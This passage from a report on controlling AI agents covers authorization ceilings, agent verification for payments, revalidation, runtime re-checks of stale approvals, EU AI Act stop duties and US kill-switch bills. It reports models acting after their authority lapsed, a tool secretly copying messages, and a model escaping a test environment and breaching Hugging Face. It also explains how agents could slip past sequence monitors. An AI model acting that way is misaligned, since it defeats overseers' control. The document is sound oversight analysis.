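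Earned authority also tends to accumulate, because old evidence does not expire on its own. Zhang and Zhang recommend removing permissions that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces the expected harm from ordinary mistakes but leaves the worst case unchanged, because the agent can earn the permission back the same way as before.

They prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling:

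$$\text{Eff}(S_t,a_t) \subseteq \text{Req}(a_t) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

Eff is the set of effects that action $a_t$ actually has when the agent and its surroundings are in state $S_t$, and Req is the set that the monitor verified when the agent requested the action. The proof assumes that every protected action goes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, that any authority the agent delegates also stays within a ceiling, and that Req includes every effect the action will have. The last assumption is the easiest to break. The postmark-mcp tool was asked to send one message and also sent a hidden copy, so its effects went beyond the request and the guarantee would have failed.

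*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar position. After a significant change to an agent, the system derives the agent's authority again from new evidence about it, and only a separate governance decision can move the ceiling on that authority. The agreement is encouraging, but the paper's argument is purely formal. It does not measure how often agents drift in practice, how often harmless changes would suspend a grant, or how much those suspensions would disrupt work. The user also still has to choose a ceiling low enough to give protection but high enough to avoid interrupting useful work.

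### How card networks recognise an agent

An online shop has more difficulty checking an agent than the finance department does, because the agent belongs to a customer or another company and the shop cannot inspect its settings. Card networks offer to vouch for it. Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025 to help merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. According to VentureBeat, an agent must pass vetting in Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme before it receives its own key for signing requests.

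Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says the merchant's system must reconstruct a string of text from the request's details and use the agent's public key to check that the signature matches. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* gives a sample request from an agent browsing a shop's catalogue. The signature covers the shop's domain and the page's address. It comes with its creation and expiry times, a key identifier, and a nonce, a unique value that prevents anyone who copies the request from using it again. The protocol also describes signatures for recognising the customer and making the payment.

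This check shows that the request is authentic and unaltered, but it does not show the same for the agent. Visa claims it does both, ensuring that "the request, and thus the agent, is authentic, unaltered". If the developer changed the agent's model or instructions yesterday, the agent still signs with the same key and the merchant sees a valid signature. Visa's vetting may require developers to report such changes, but the fields in Cloudflare's sample would not reveal them.

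Visa's introduction for merchants explains how to recognise an approved agent but not how Visa removes one. Visa would presumably withdraw the agent's key, and the delay before a merchant stopped accepting the agent would then depend on how long that merchant keeps a stored copy of the key. Cloudflare's sample signature is valid for an hour, so a merchant that checked only the expiry time could accept an hour-old signature from an agent that Visa had already removed. Before relying on the protocol, a merchant should ask how it will learn of a removal and how often it should refresh its keys.

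Mastercard has its own programme, Agent Pay, for purchases by agents, and Cloudflare's article is meant to help agents buy through either Visa or Mastercard. Thad Peterson, a strategic adviser at Datos Insights, told Digital Transactions that he expects two or three standards for such purchases to be adopted worldwide, so merchants may have to check under more than one standard whether an agent has been removed. If Agent Pay also relies on signed requests, it will share the main limitation of Visa's protocol, because a signature identifies the agent but doesn't describe its current state.

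### Validating agents in clinical trials

Drug companies must already show regulators that they control changes to their software, and some are now extending that practice to agents. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, present a framework for validating agents that help to plan and run clinical trials. Most of them work at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the clinical-research company IQVIA, and AstraZeneca funded the work. They compared existing regulations and standards, interviewed 18 experts and reviewed 113 sources. Of those sources, 98 dealt with models that drift or keep learning, but only 5 with the limits of an agent's autonomy and the points where human approval is required.

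Under VITAL, a company defines the agent's use and risk, sets controls, tests its behaviour and documents the evidence. The tests cover the steps the agent takes as well as its final answer. One example is an agent at AstraZeneca that ranks hospitals and clinics as possible sites for recruiting trial patients. It may read the trial's requirements correctly and find the right recruitment history, but still produce a plausible but wrong ranking because the figures on current capacity were lost when one component passed its results to the next.

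A score determines how much testing an agent needs:

$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}}$$

*A* runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. The multipliers rise when actions are hard to undo, when the reasoning is hard to follow and when patients could be harmed. The site-ranking agent scores 5.5 × 1.0 × 1.25 × 1.0, or about 6.9, a moderate risk. An agent that weighs up trial designs scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 30.4, a very high risk. Agents involved in direct patient care fall into one of the top two risk categories whatever their score.

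After approval, the site-ranking agent needs revalidation whenever there is a material change to how it reads trial requirements or to its data sources, ranking criteria or weights, component versions, permissions or intended use. Each approval record lists the claims the approval depends on and the configuration it applies to, which Burugupalli and colleagues call the "validity envelope". The record also names in advance the changes, observations or failures that would reopen the decision. If one of them occurs, staff keep the old record as history and make a new decision.

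This method is more precise than a list of component types because it connects each change to the reasons for the approval. Suppose the finance department approved the invoice agent partly because it never paid an invoice without a matching purchase order in 500 tests. Staff must repeat those tests if the agent gets a new model, because the old results no longer support the claim, but not if only the greeting in its e-mails changes. VITAL also lets a company reuse old evidence that supports a specific claim, concerns a similar use and configuration, and has not been undermined by a later change. For example, a company that replaces only the ranking component could keep its test results for the component that reads trial requirements.

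### Whether re-approval can keep up with updates

Requiring the same full validation for every change creates serious problems. If a supplier updates its model every month and a full validation takes six weeks, staff will never finish validating one version before the next arrives. The organisation would have to keep the agent on an old version, which might work until the supplier withdraws it, or approve updates without examining them. Teams would also have a strong reason to stop reporting changes.

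The usual view is that only material changes need a new approval. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* accepts that some of what an agent learns is irrelevant to its authority, and Burugupalli and colleagues limit revalidation to material changes in all four of their examples. This is reasonable, but deciding which changes are material is hard. A team that wants the new model has an incentive to call the update minor. Several minor updates can also add up to a large change, as ESMA warned about trading algorithms.

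VITAL's risk score isn't enough to make that decision. It mainly describes how the agent is used, so replacing one language model with another would usually leave all four numbers unchanged. Even a change of access may leave the agent in the same risk category. An agent that analyses disease data scores 10, just inside the high category, and Burugupalli and colleagues mention write access as a reason to reconsider its classification. If write access raised its reversibility multiplier from 1.0 to the maximum of 1.5, the score would rise to 15, which is still in the high category. The categories also depend on multipliers that Burugupalli and colleagues call illustrative. When they tried a set with smaller differences, three of their four examples moved down a category.

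Neither Burugupalli and colleagues nor Zhang and Zhang have validated a test of whether a change to an agent is material, though both propose ways to do so. Burugupalli and colleagues plan a 12- to 18-month study of three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. They suggest having assessors apply the framework before and after planned changes to the model, the document collection, the permissions or the position of human checks, without knowing which changes the researchers expect to matter. If the framework works well, the amount of validation it requires should rise or fall after an important change and stay the same after a trivial one.

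Blinding the assessors is sensible, but this test would still score them against the researchers' own expectations. If the researchers expected a model update to be harmless and it doubled the number of wrong payments, an assessor who ignored the update would be marked correct. The study that Zhang and Zhang propose would help because it would run the same tasks before and after each change, then count the unauthorised actions that followed, the harmless changes that caused a suspension, and the times users had to authorise the agent again.

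Until someone has done this work, an organisation can rerun a fixed set of tests after every update, even a small one. The set has to be fairly large. If an update causes the agent to mishandle one invoice in 200, a set of 100 typical invoices has about a 61% chance of missing the fault, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 600. Software can run these tests overnight if staff have already recorded the right answer for each invoice.

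A ceiling on what an agent can do alone reduces the harm from misjudging whether a change is material. The finance department could lower the payment limit from $2,500 to $500 after each model update, send larger invoices to a person, and restore the original limit once a clerk has checked 200 payments. At two minutes each, the checks would take less than seven hours, which is manageable once a month. This approach would help much less with the site-ranking agent, because a payment limit doesn't cap the harm from recruiting patients at the wrong hospitals. A drug company therefore has more reason to repeat the full validation when it is unsure whether a change is material.

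## When agent and tool are valid but the action is not: an insurance claim

An insurer lets an AI agent approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves one for $4,800, based on the estimate in the file. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, and only a senior reviewer may approve that much. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) uses this case to show how a correct approval can go out of date.

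All three checks pass at the moment of payment. The agent is active, it has an owner, and nobody has changed its model or instructions. The payment tool is the approved version from the approved supplier. A $5,000 limit on each payment would not stop the payment, because the agent still proposes to pay $4,800. The insurer would then pay an amount that is probably wrong, on a claim the agent no longer has the authority to settle.

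Similar faults have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and its repair) for three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. In OpenClaw, for example, the agent would run a script the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common these faults are.

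An agent can't be relied on to notice the change itself. Santos-Grueiro told five language models that they could make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held, then altered the approval or one of the conditions partway through the task. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. A notice reduced those numbers to one and zero. Notices are worth sending, but a change can come after the agent last looks, so the payment still needs its own check.

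### Tying the permission to the facts

Bhadane and colleagues separate an approval, which is a decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is permission to carry out that decision. A control program outside the agent issues the allowance and records every input to the decision. For this claim, the inputs include the $4,800 estimate, the current version of the $5,000 rule, the agent's authority and the documents the insurer requires. The program adds new events to an ordered log, and nobody can alter earlier entries.

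When the revised estimate enters the log, the program detects a change to a recorded input, cancels the allowance and runs the decision again. The claim now goes to a senior reviewer. After the review, the program checks all current requirements before it issues a new allowance. A change to the claimant's phone number would not cancel the old allowance, because the decision did not depend on that number.

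A cancelled allowance stays cancelled, even if a third estimate brings the loss back to $4,800. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* is equally strict. It uses version numbers much as Zhu and Wang do, and an action with an old number fails even if the agent's authority has since grown. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies the idea to invoices. If the company blocks a supplier after someone has approved a payment to it, the approval no longer works.

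This method depends on a complete list of inputs. In a live test described in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent session asked for approval to write to a file, and a second session saved a newer version while the first was waiting. The software then rechecked who was acting, the file's location, the type of operation and the permission, but not the file's version. Everything it checked was valid, so the first session overwrote the newer text. An insurer could make the same mistake by leaving the policy's deductible off the list. A change to the deductible would then not cancel anything.

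Log entries must also be prompt and accurate. If the revised estimate sits in an inbox for two days before anyone enters it, the old allowance remains valid for those two days. If the software that reads documents records $2,700 instead of $7,200, the control program will make the wrong decision every time.

### Checking again at the moment of payment

Suppose the program confirms the allowance at ten o'clock, the revised estimate arrives a second later, and the payment goes out a second after that. The payment is wrong even though the check was correct when it ran. Bhadane and colleagues therefore require the final check and the call to the payment tool to form a single step, so that no new event can enter the log between them.

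An ordinary second check leaves this gap open. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, one service held the approvals and another made the changes. A re-check just before each change stopped all 15 attempts whose approval had already lapsed, but none of the 15 whose approval lapsed after the re-check.

When two services are involved, the approval service can issue a single-use permission for the exact action, tied to the current version of the record. The other service uses up that permission in the same step as the change. This closes most of the gap, but a permission already issued stays usable until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk but causes more legitimate actions to fail. The whole process took about 50 milliseconds in the tests, which is negligible for an insurance payment.

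The insurer's bank will rarely be able to take part in such a step. Bhadane and colleagues claim only that the allowance is valid when the payment leaves the insurer's control. If the revised estimate arrives after that, the insurer may have to recover the money.

Other agents' actions can also make an approval out of date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 units of budget. Two agents each check a transfer of one unit at the same time, both checks pass, and the team spends 11. In a test with 256 competing transfers and enough budget for 50, systems that checked first and paid afterwards let through about 80, while systems that combined the two steps let through exactly 50.

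Re-checking can waste approvers' time. Peng and Wu ran a test in which some transfers waited one second for approval while others competed for the same budget. Re-checking alone voided every approval, because the competing transfers had used the money by the time the approval arrived. Reserving the money in advance preserved every approval but slowed other work. With 64 teams, 12% of unrelated transfers were completed during the wait when money was reserved, compared with 18% under re-checking.

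The insurer could likewise reserve $7,200 while the senior reviewer reads the file. But reserving the money doesn't prevent someone from revising the estimate again before the reviewer finishes, so some repeat reviews are unavoidable.

### Access to a tool and standing to decide

Bhadane and colleagues also describe an application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million. At that value, the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter to approve the policy. Software that reads the documents finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, and a junior underwriter approves it based on that summary.

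The junior underwriter has all the technical permissions needed to issue the policy but lacks standing, which is authority under the business rules to make this decision in this case. Standing can depend on the value insured, the product, the jurisdiction and the separation of duties between staff. A register of permitted tools cannot establish standing, because it differs from one application to the next. The claims agent also lost its standing when the estimate rose to $7,200, although its access to the payment tool had not changed.

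The agent's summary is a separate problem because it contradicts the three exceptions. The control program stores the exceptions as facts and the summary as an assertion, so a reviewer can see that they disagree. If the insurer kept only the summary, nobody could find the contradiction later. The program can detect a missing document or a conflict with the recorded facts, but it cannot tell whether a well-supported judgement is right, so it refers such questions to a person.

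A senior underwriter then reads all three exceptions and approves the policy. Before the insurer issues it, an inspection company reports a fourth exception. The right person made the decision and the tool is valid, but the approval is out of date, so the program cancels the allowance.

### Seven possible responses

The control program chooses one of seven responses. The examples in the table are partly invented.

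| Response | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action meets every requirement | The estimate is still $4,800 |
| Monitor | Some doubt remains about an action that staff can reverse or compensate for | The agent moves a claim to another queue for a weak reason |
| Require evidence | A required document is missing | The property owner has not signed the statement of values |
| Escalate | The decision needs more authority or judgement | The estimate rises to $7,200 |
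| Pause | The governing rule is unclear, or an allowance needs a new decision | A new approval limit takes effect while a claim is open |
| Deny | Nobody may take the action | The insurer has not filed the type of policy with the regulator |
| Roll back | A wrong action has already taken effect | The insurer recovers a payment |

An engineer, not the agent, labels each type of action in advance as reversible, compensable or irreversible. In the typical responses that Bhadane and colleagues list, this label affects what happens before an action only when some doubt remains about the agent's reasoning. The agent may then continue under observation if the action is reversible or compensable, but an irreversible action must go to a person. The label doesn't change the response to missing evidence, insufficient standing or a prohibited action. When an action has several problems, the most restrictive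 response applies.

After an action has taken effect, its label determines whether a rollback is possible. An insurer that labels payments as compensable relies on getting the money back, which may be difficult once the claimant has spent it. Sending a claimant's medical report to an outsider should always count as irreversible, because nobody can take back a disclosure.

### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without. They used no language model and no live systems. For comparison, they ran the same cases through a system that judged each action only once.

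| Result | Judged once | Re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date approvals found, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Affected actions held in time | 0 | 14 |
| Affected actions compensated afterwards | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful effects, of 23 actions that the final facts did not permit | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Valid cases held unnecessarily, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The program had correctly allowed the action that needed compensation, but the facts changed before the outside system completed it. Both systems also caught eight failures that were already present when the agent proposed the action.

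The replay illustrates how the design works but is not evidence that it is better than the alternatives. The comparison system could not have found any of the 15 out-of-date approvals, because the researchers built it never to recheck approvals. They also wrote the rules and the cases. They acknowledge that a system that applied current policy at payment could catch many of the same changes, but they did not test one. For the $7,200 claim, looking up the latest estimate just before paying would be enough, although it would not show which approval the payment relied on. Two of the four authors use RunCtrl e-mail addresses, which suggests an interest in selling this kind of control.

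In Santos-Grueiro's tests, services that ran the full check themselves, in the same step as the change, blocked as many unauthorised actions as services behind a separate control program. An insurer may therefore be able to add the check to its existing payment system.

The replay is more useful for showing the drawbacks of re-checking. Re-checking almost tripled the number of actions sent to a person, which makes careless approvals more likely. The program also unnecessarily held the valid case in which the amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit. The insurer could avoid such holds by recording only that the estimate was below $5,000, but the agent could then pay $4,800 on a claim whose latest estimate was $3,000.

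Which changes cancel an allowance also matters. Bhadane and colleagues wrote five more cases with many irrelevant events and no out-of-date approvals. A version of the program that treated every change to the file as relevant made 74 repeat decisions and five unnecessary cancellations. The version that tracked only the recorded inputs made no repeat decisions or unnecessary cancellations, but the researchers knew what the cases contained when they chose those inputs.

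### When each step is permitted but the sequence is not

Suppose the claims agent reads a claimant's medical report and later e-mails a repair company. It is permitted to do both, and every fact behind both actions is current, but together the two actions may disclose the claimant's medical history. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many of the violations organisations care about arise from sequences like this one, and that inspecting any single step would not reveal them.

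FINOS's suggestion of listing tools that an agent may not combine would prevent the disclosure, but the claims agent needs both tools for its ordinary work. Kaptein and colleagues instead propose rules that depend on what the agent has already done. Each rule *j* gives a score from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the next action would break it:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

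*A* is the agent, $P_i$ is the list of steps it has taken so far, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control uses only the agent and the type of action.

One such rule covers data leaks. If the organisation rates its data from 0 to 4 and the medical report is a 3, any message to an outsider scores 0 before the agent reads the report and 3/4 afterwards. A second rule blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless a person has given approval earlier in the task. A third stops an agent that has read data on one side of an information barrier, such as a bank's confidential deals, from working with the other side. This rule depends on the shared record because the restricted data may have passed through several agents.

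The system can apply these rules using a short running summary instead of rereading the whole history each time. The summary can include the most sensitive data read so far, whether a person has approved, and the number of steps. Kaptein and colleagues expect each check to add little to the time the language model already takes, but they report no measurements.

The larger cost is probably false alarms. The data-leak rule depends on what the agent has read, not on what the message contains, so an e-mail that only confirms an appointment also scores 0.75. Low scores can add up as well, because the system combines them into the probability that the action breaks at least one rule:

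$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If ten rules each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40. A system that blocks actions above 0.30 would block this action, even though each individual score is low. The formula also assumes that the rules are independent, so two rules that respond to the same risk count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules in a mode that only records their scores before allowing them to block actions.

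Nobody yet has enough labelled records to show that a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of a violation. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, and their paper uses Kyvvu's product as an example. The product currently treats the scores as measures of severity. The product's shared record also updates with a short delay, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once, as in the budget example, where two agents overspent. The log also needs protection because it contains the sensitive data that the rules are meant to guard.

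*Sapien* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lists the sequences an agent may follow. It permits a call only if that call and the ones before it form the beginning of an allowed sequence. A rule can also carry values from one step to the next, for example to require that the claim the agent pays is the one it assessed. This approach would block the e-mail to the repair company unless an allowed sequence included it, but it would also block useful sequences that nobody had thought of. Some of *Sapien*'s conditions rely on a language model's judgement, which makes them less predictable than fixed rules.

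Both approaches work only for steps the system can observe. An agent that writes and runs a program may read the report and send the e-mail in what looks like one step. Kaptein and colleagues would also keep a separate record of sensitive data for each active task, so an agent that stored the medical details in memory might be able to send them during a later task without raising the score. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called GAAP that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which would help with this. Agents that run on a supplier's computers are harder to control, because the customer may receive only a log of completed steps. In that case, the same rules can detect a disclosure only after it has happened.

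## Legal duties and official guidance on stopping AI systems

When an agent runs on a supplier's computers, the customer may be unable to stop it without the supplier's help. The EU AI Act gives duties to both. The supplier is usually the "provider", which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The customer is usually the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. A bank that builds and uses its own agent is both provider and deployer.

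Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a system so that a person can interrupt it. Article 20 requires the provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend a system that may endanger people. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents that pay invoices or settle claims do not count as high-risk.

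### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. Classification under Annex III depends on whether the provider intends the agent for one of the high-risk purposes listed there, not on how many steps the agent takes on its own.

| Task of the agent | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not as credit scoring, which excludes it |
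| Assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Settling a claim on commercial property | Usually not |
| Deciding for a public body who receives benefits | Yes |
| Screening job applicants | Yes |
| Paying suppliers' invoices | Usually not |

These duties would not normally apply to the invoice agent in the first section, because they protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than guard companies against losses. Hospital agents can also be high-risk if they are part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

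A provider can avoid the high-risk label by documenting that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only puts application forms into a standard format. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, which rules out credit-scoring agents. An agent can also become high-risk after purchase. If a bank buys a general office agent and uses it to score loan applicants, the bank takes on the provider's duties as well as its own.

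These duties are not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, moved the start of the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, keeps the original wording of the duty to provide a stop. Outside the public sector, an agent already in use on the starting date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing its language model might count as such a change, so a bank's older agent may not stay exempt.

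Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the technical detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the system of a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards missed their 2025 deadline, which was one of the main reasons for the postponement. Until the Official Journal lists a standard on human oversight, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as a sufficient way to stop its system. Some national authorities offer guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but following it does not give a provider the same legal presumption.

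### Who must act, and on what trigger

| Article | Who must act | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Before sale or first use | Enable the people overseeing the system to interrupt it |
| 20 | Provider | Reason to consider that the system does not conform with the Act | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform those who supply and use it |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to consider that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay", and suspend use |

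Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. For a factory robot, it fairly obviously means that the arm stops moving and nobody gets hurt. But an agent stopped halfway through a loan application leaves records in several systems, and someone has to decide whether the application should wait, go to a member of staff or start again.

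Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. A provider could therefore sell an agent without a stop button and instruct the bank to install a gate in front of its lending system. The gate may well be the better place for the stop, but the bank must follow the provider's instructions, so it should find out before buying how much of the stop it will have to build.

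Under Article 20, a provider that withdraws a system keeps it from reaching further customers. Recalling the system means getting it back from existing customers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. For an agent that runs on the provider's own servers, disabling it may mean switching it off for every customer at once.

The threshold for a deployer to act is deliberately low. A bank needs only a reason to consider that the system "may" present a risk. It does not have to look for the cause first, which is what Knight Capital's staff did. However, the risk must go beyond what is reasonable for the system's purpose. A few wrong scores may not meet that test, and an agent that granted loans too generously but lost only the bank's money would not meet it.

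The phrase "without undue delay" applies to the bank's duty to inform others. The same sentence then requires the bank to suspend use, but sets no deadline. A bank that reported a danger to its supervisor and kept scoring would find it very hard to defend itself, but the wording leaves some room to argue about whether a delay of an hour or a day before suspending use is acceptable.

There is also an exception for banks, which satisfy the duty to monitor a high-risk system if they comply with the governance rules in EU financial law. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend appears to remain. Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties.

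### A credit-scoring agent with a faulty tool

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring agent that handles 20 loan applications an hour, day and night. The agent reads an applicant's bank statements, calls a tool that estimates income, and sends a score to the lending system, which issues refusals overnight. At nine on Monday morning, the supplier of the income tool releases an update that undercounts part-time earnings, which lowers many women's scores. A credit officer notices the pattern at noon on Wednesday, after the agent has scored about 1,000 applications using the updated tool.

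The officer now has reason to consider that the agent may be discriminating, which is a risk to a fundamental right. Under Article 26(5), the bank must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authority. The bank must already have assigned oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. If the officer is not one of them, the decision time in the first section's bound on loss includes the time needed to find someone who is.

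Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a maximum stop delay. If the stop button prevents new logins but the agent's current token works for another hour, the agent will score 20 more people. The EU's trading rules do set a time limit for alerts, which must appear within five seconds. A provider could argue that an hour's delay is "appropriate and proportionate", the general qualification in Article 14(4), for a system that scores loans rather than trades shares. The bank would do better to specify a maximum delay in its contract.

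The in-flight actions here are scores that the lending system has accepted but not yet turned into letters. Halting the agent does not stop those letters from going out. Article 14(4)(d) helps because it requires the provider to enable overseers to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output. But it does not require overseers to do so, and nothing in Article 26(5) requires the bank to hold the letters or review the 1,000 earlier scores. EU data-protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but an applicant who never learns of the error is unlikely to try.

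The Act is also unclear about sub-agents. Suppose the agent passes self-employed applicants to a second agent run by another company. Whether a stop must reach the second agent depends on whether it belongs to the same "system", which depends largely on what the provider included when it assessed the product. The bank could suspend the agent it bought, tell its supervisor so in good faith, and still receive scores from the second. The bank should ask for a list of every agent that can act on its applications.

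Article 25(4) is the provision most relevant to the faulty tool. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of tools built into it, with an exception for many free and open-source tools. The agreement must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could therefore require suppliers to announce updates, but the Act does not require anyone to check the tool's version at each call. A gate that compared versions would have blocked the first call on Monday morning, before the agent had scored anyone with the faulty tool.

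The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change not foreseen in the original assessment that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Certain changes that the provider describes in advance need no new assessment, much as Zhang and Zhang's "transition envelope" lists the changes after which a grant remains valid. An update that a tool supplier makes on its own fits poorly into this scheme, because the provider neither planned nor made it.

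The Act also sets no conditions for restarting the agent. After the provider has repaired it, the bank may use it again once the bank no longer has reason to consider it dangerous. No outside body has to approve the restart, even if the repair counts as a substantial modification, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own products. A prudent bank would first run the 1,000 applications through the repaired agent and compare the scores.

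The provider may also disagree that anything is wrong. A risk is enough to trigger the bank's duty, but the provider has to disable or recall the agent only when it has reason to think the agent breaks the rules. Once it knows of the risk, the provider must investigate and inform the authority, but other banks could keep using the agent while it does so. If the authority finds a breach, it can give the provider up to 15 working days to act. At 20 applications an hour, another bank that had noticed nothing could score about 10,000 more people in those three weeks. For banks, the authority is normally their financial supervisor, which may have other powers to act sooner.

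### The American kill-switch bills

The United States has no general federal counterpart to these articles. The main proposal for one is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Its duties would depend on a model's cost and the revenue it brings in, whereas the EU's depend on a system's purpose.

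The sponsors' draft of 13 July covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would not normally cover a bank that uses such a system to score borrowers, or the supplier of the bank's credit-scoring agent, unless that supplier earned at least $500 million from the system. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would revise these definitions every year through CISA, its cybersecurity agency, as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* explains.

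Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

DHS could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to court. Defying an order could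 cost the company $20 million a day.

The draft requires stronger confirmation than many technical systems do. The company would have to confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order, and DHS would then have to verify this through an audit, system data or an inspection. Zhu and Wang's experiments showed why a confirmation alone is weak evidence. The draft sets no fixed deadline for stopping the system, and it does not mention payments or messages that customers' agents have already sent.

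The bill might not cover the incidents its sponsors cite. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two of them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier, the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities.

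Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing, and that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. DHS could perhaps extend the bill to unreleased models by rule, but the draft does not let it change the definition of an incident. A court might accept the argument that the test ended when the model left its controlled environment. The Anthropic case is harder to cover because it involved a dangerous ability rather than an incident, and DHS could issue an order only after an incident had occurred.

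The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would be broader. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, including against a model still in testing.

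In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a much simpler proposal in September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced AI models to install a means of shutting them down. The companies, not the government, would be responsible for using it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

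The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it to pass before the new Congress begins in January, when its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators of both parties expected none of the AI bills then before them to advance. Democrats have since won both chambers, which may help Lieu, who is joining the party's House leadership. But Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that President Trump promised before the election to veto Democratic legislation.

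### Disruption, and who holds the switch

Supporters of the House bill argue that no American law guarantees that a company can shut down its own model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, adds in the sponsors' announcement that developers that can reliably stop their models will be able to sell to more cautious customers. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to develop this ability without a law. A better argument for the bill is that customers can't build this control themselves. A bank can suspend its own agent, but it can't stop the same model from causing harm through thousands of other organisations' agents.

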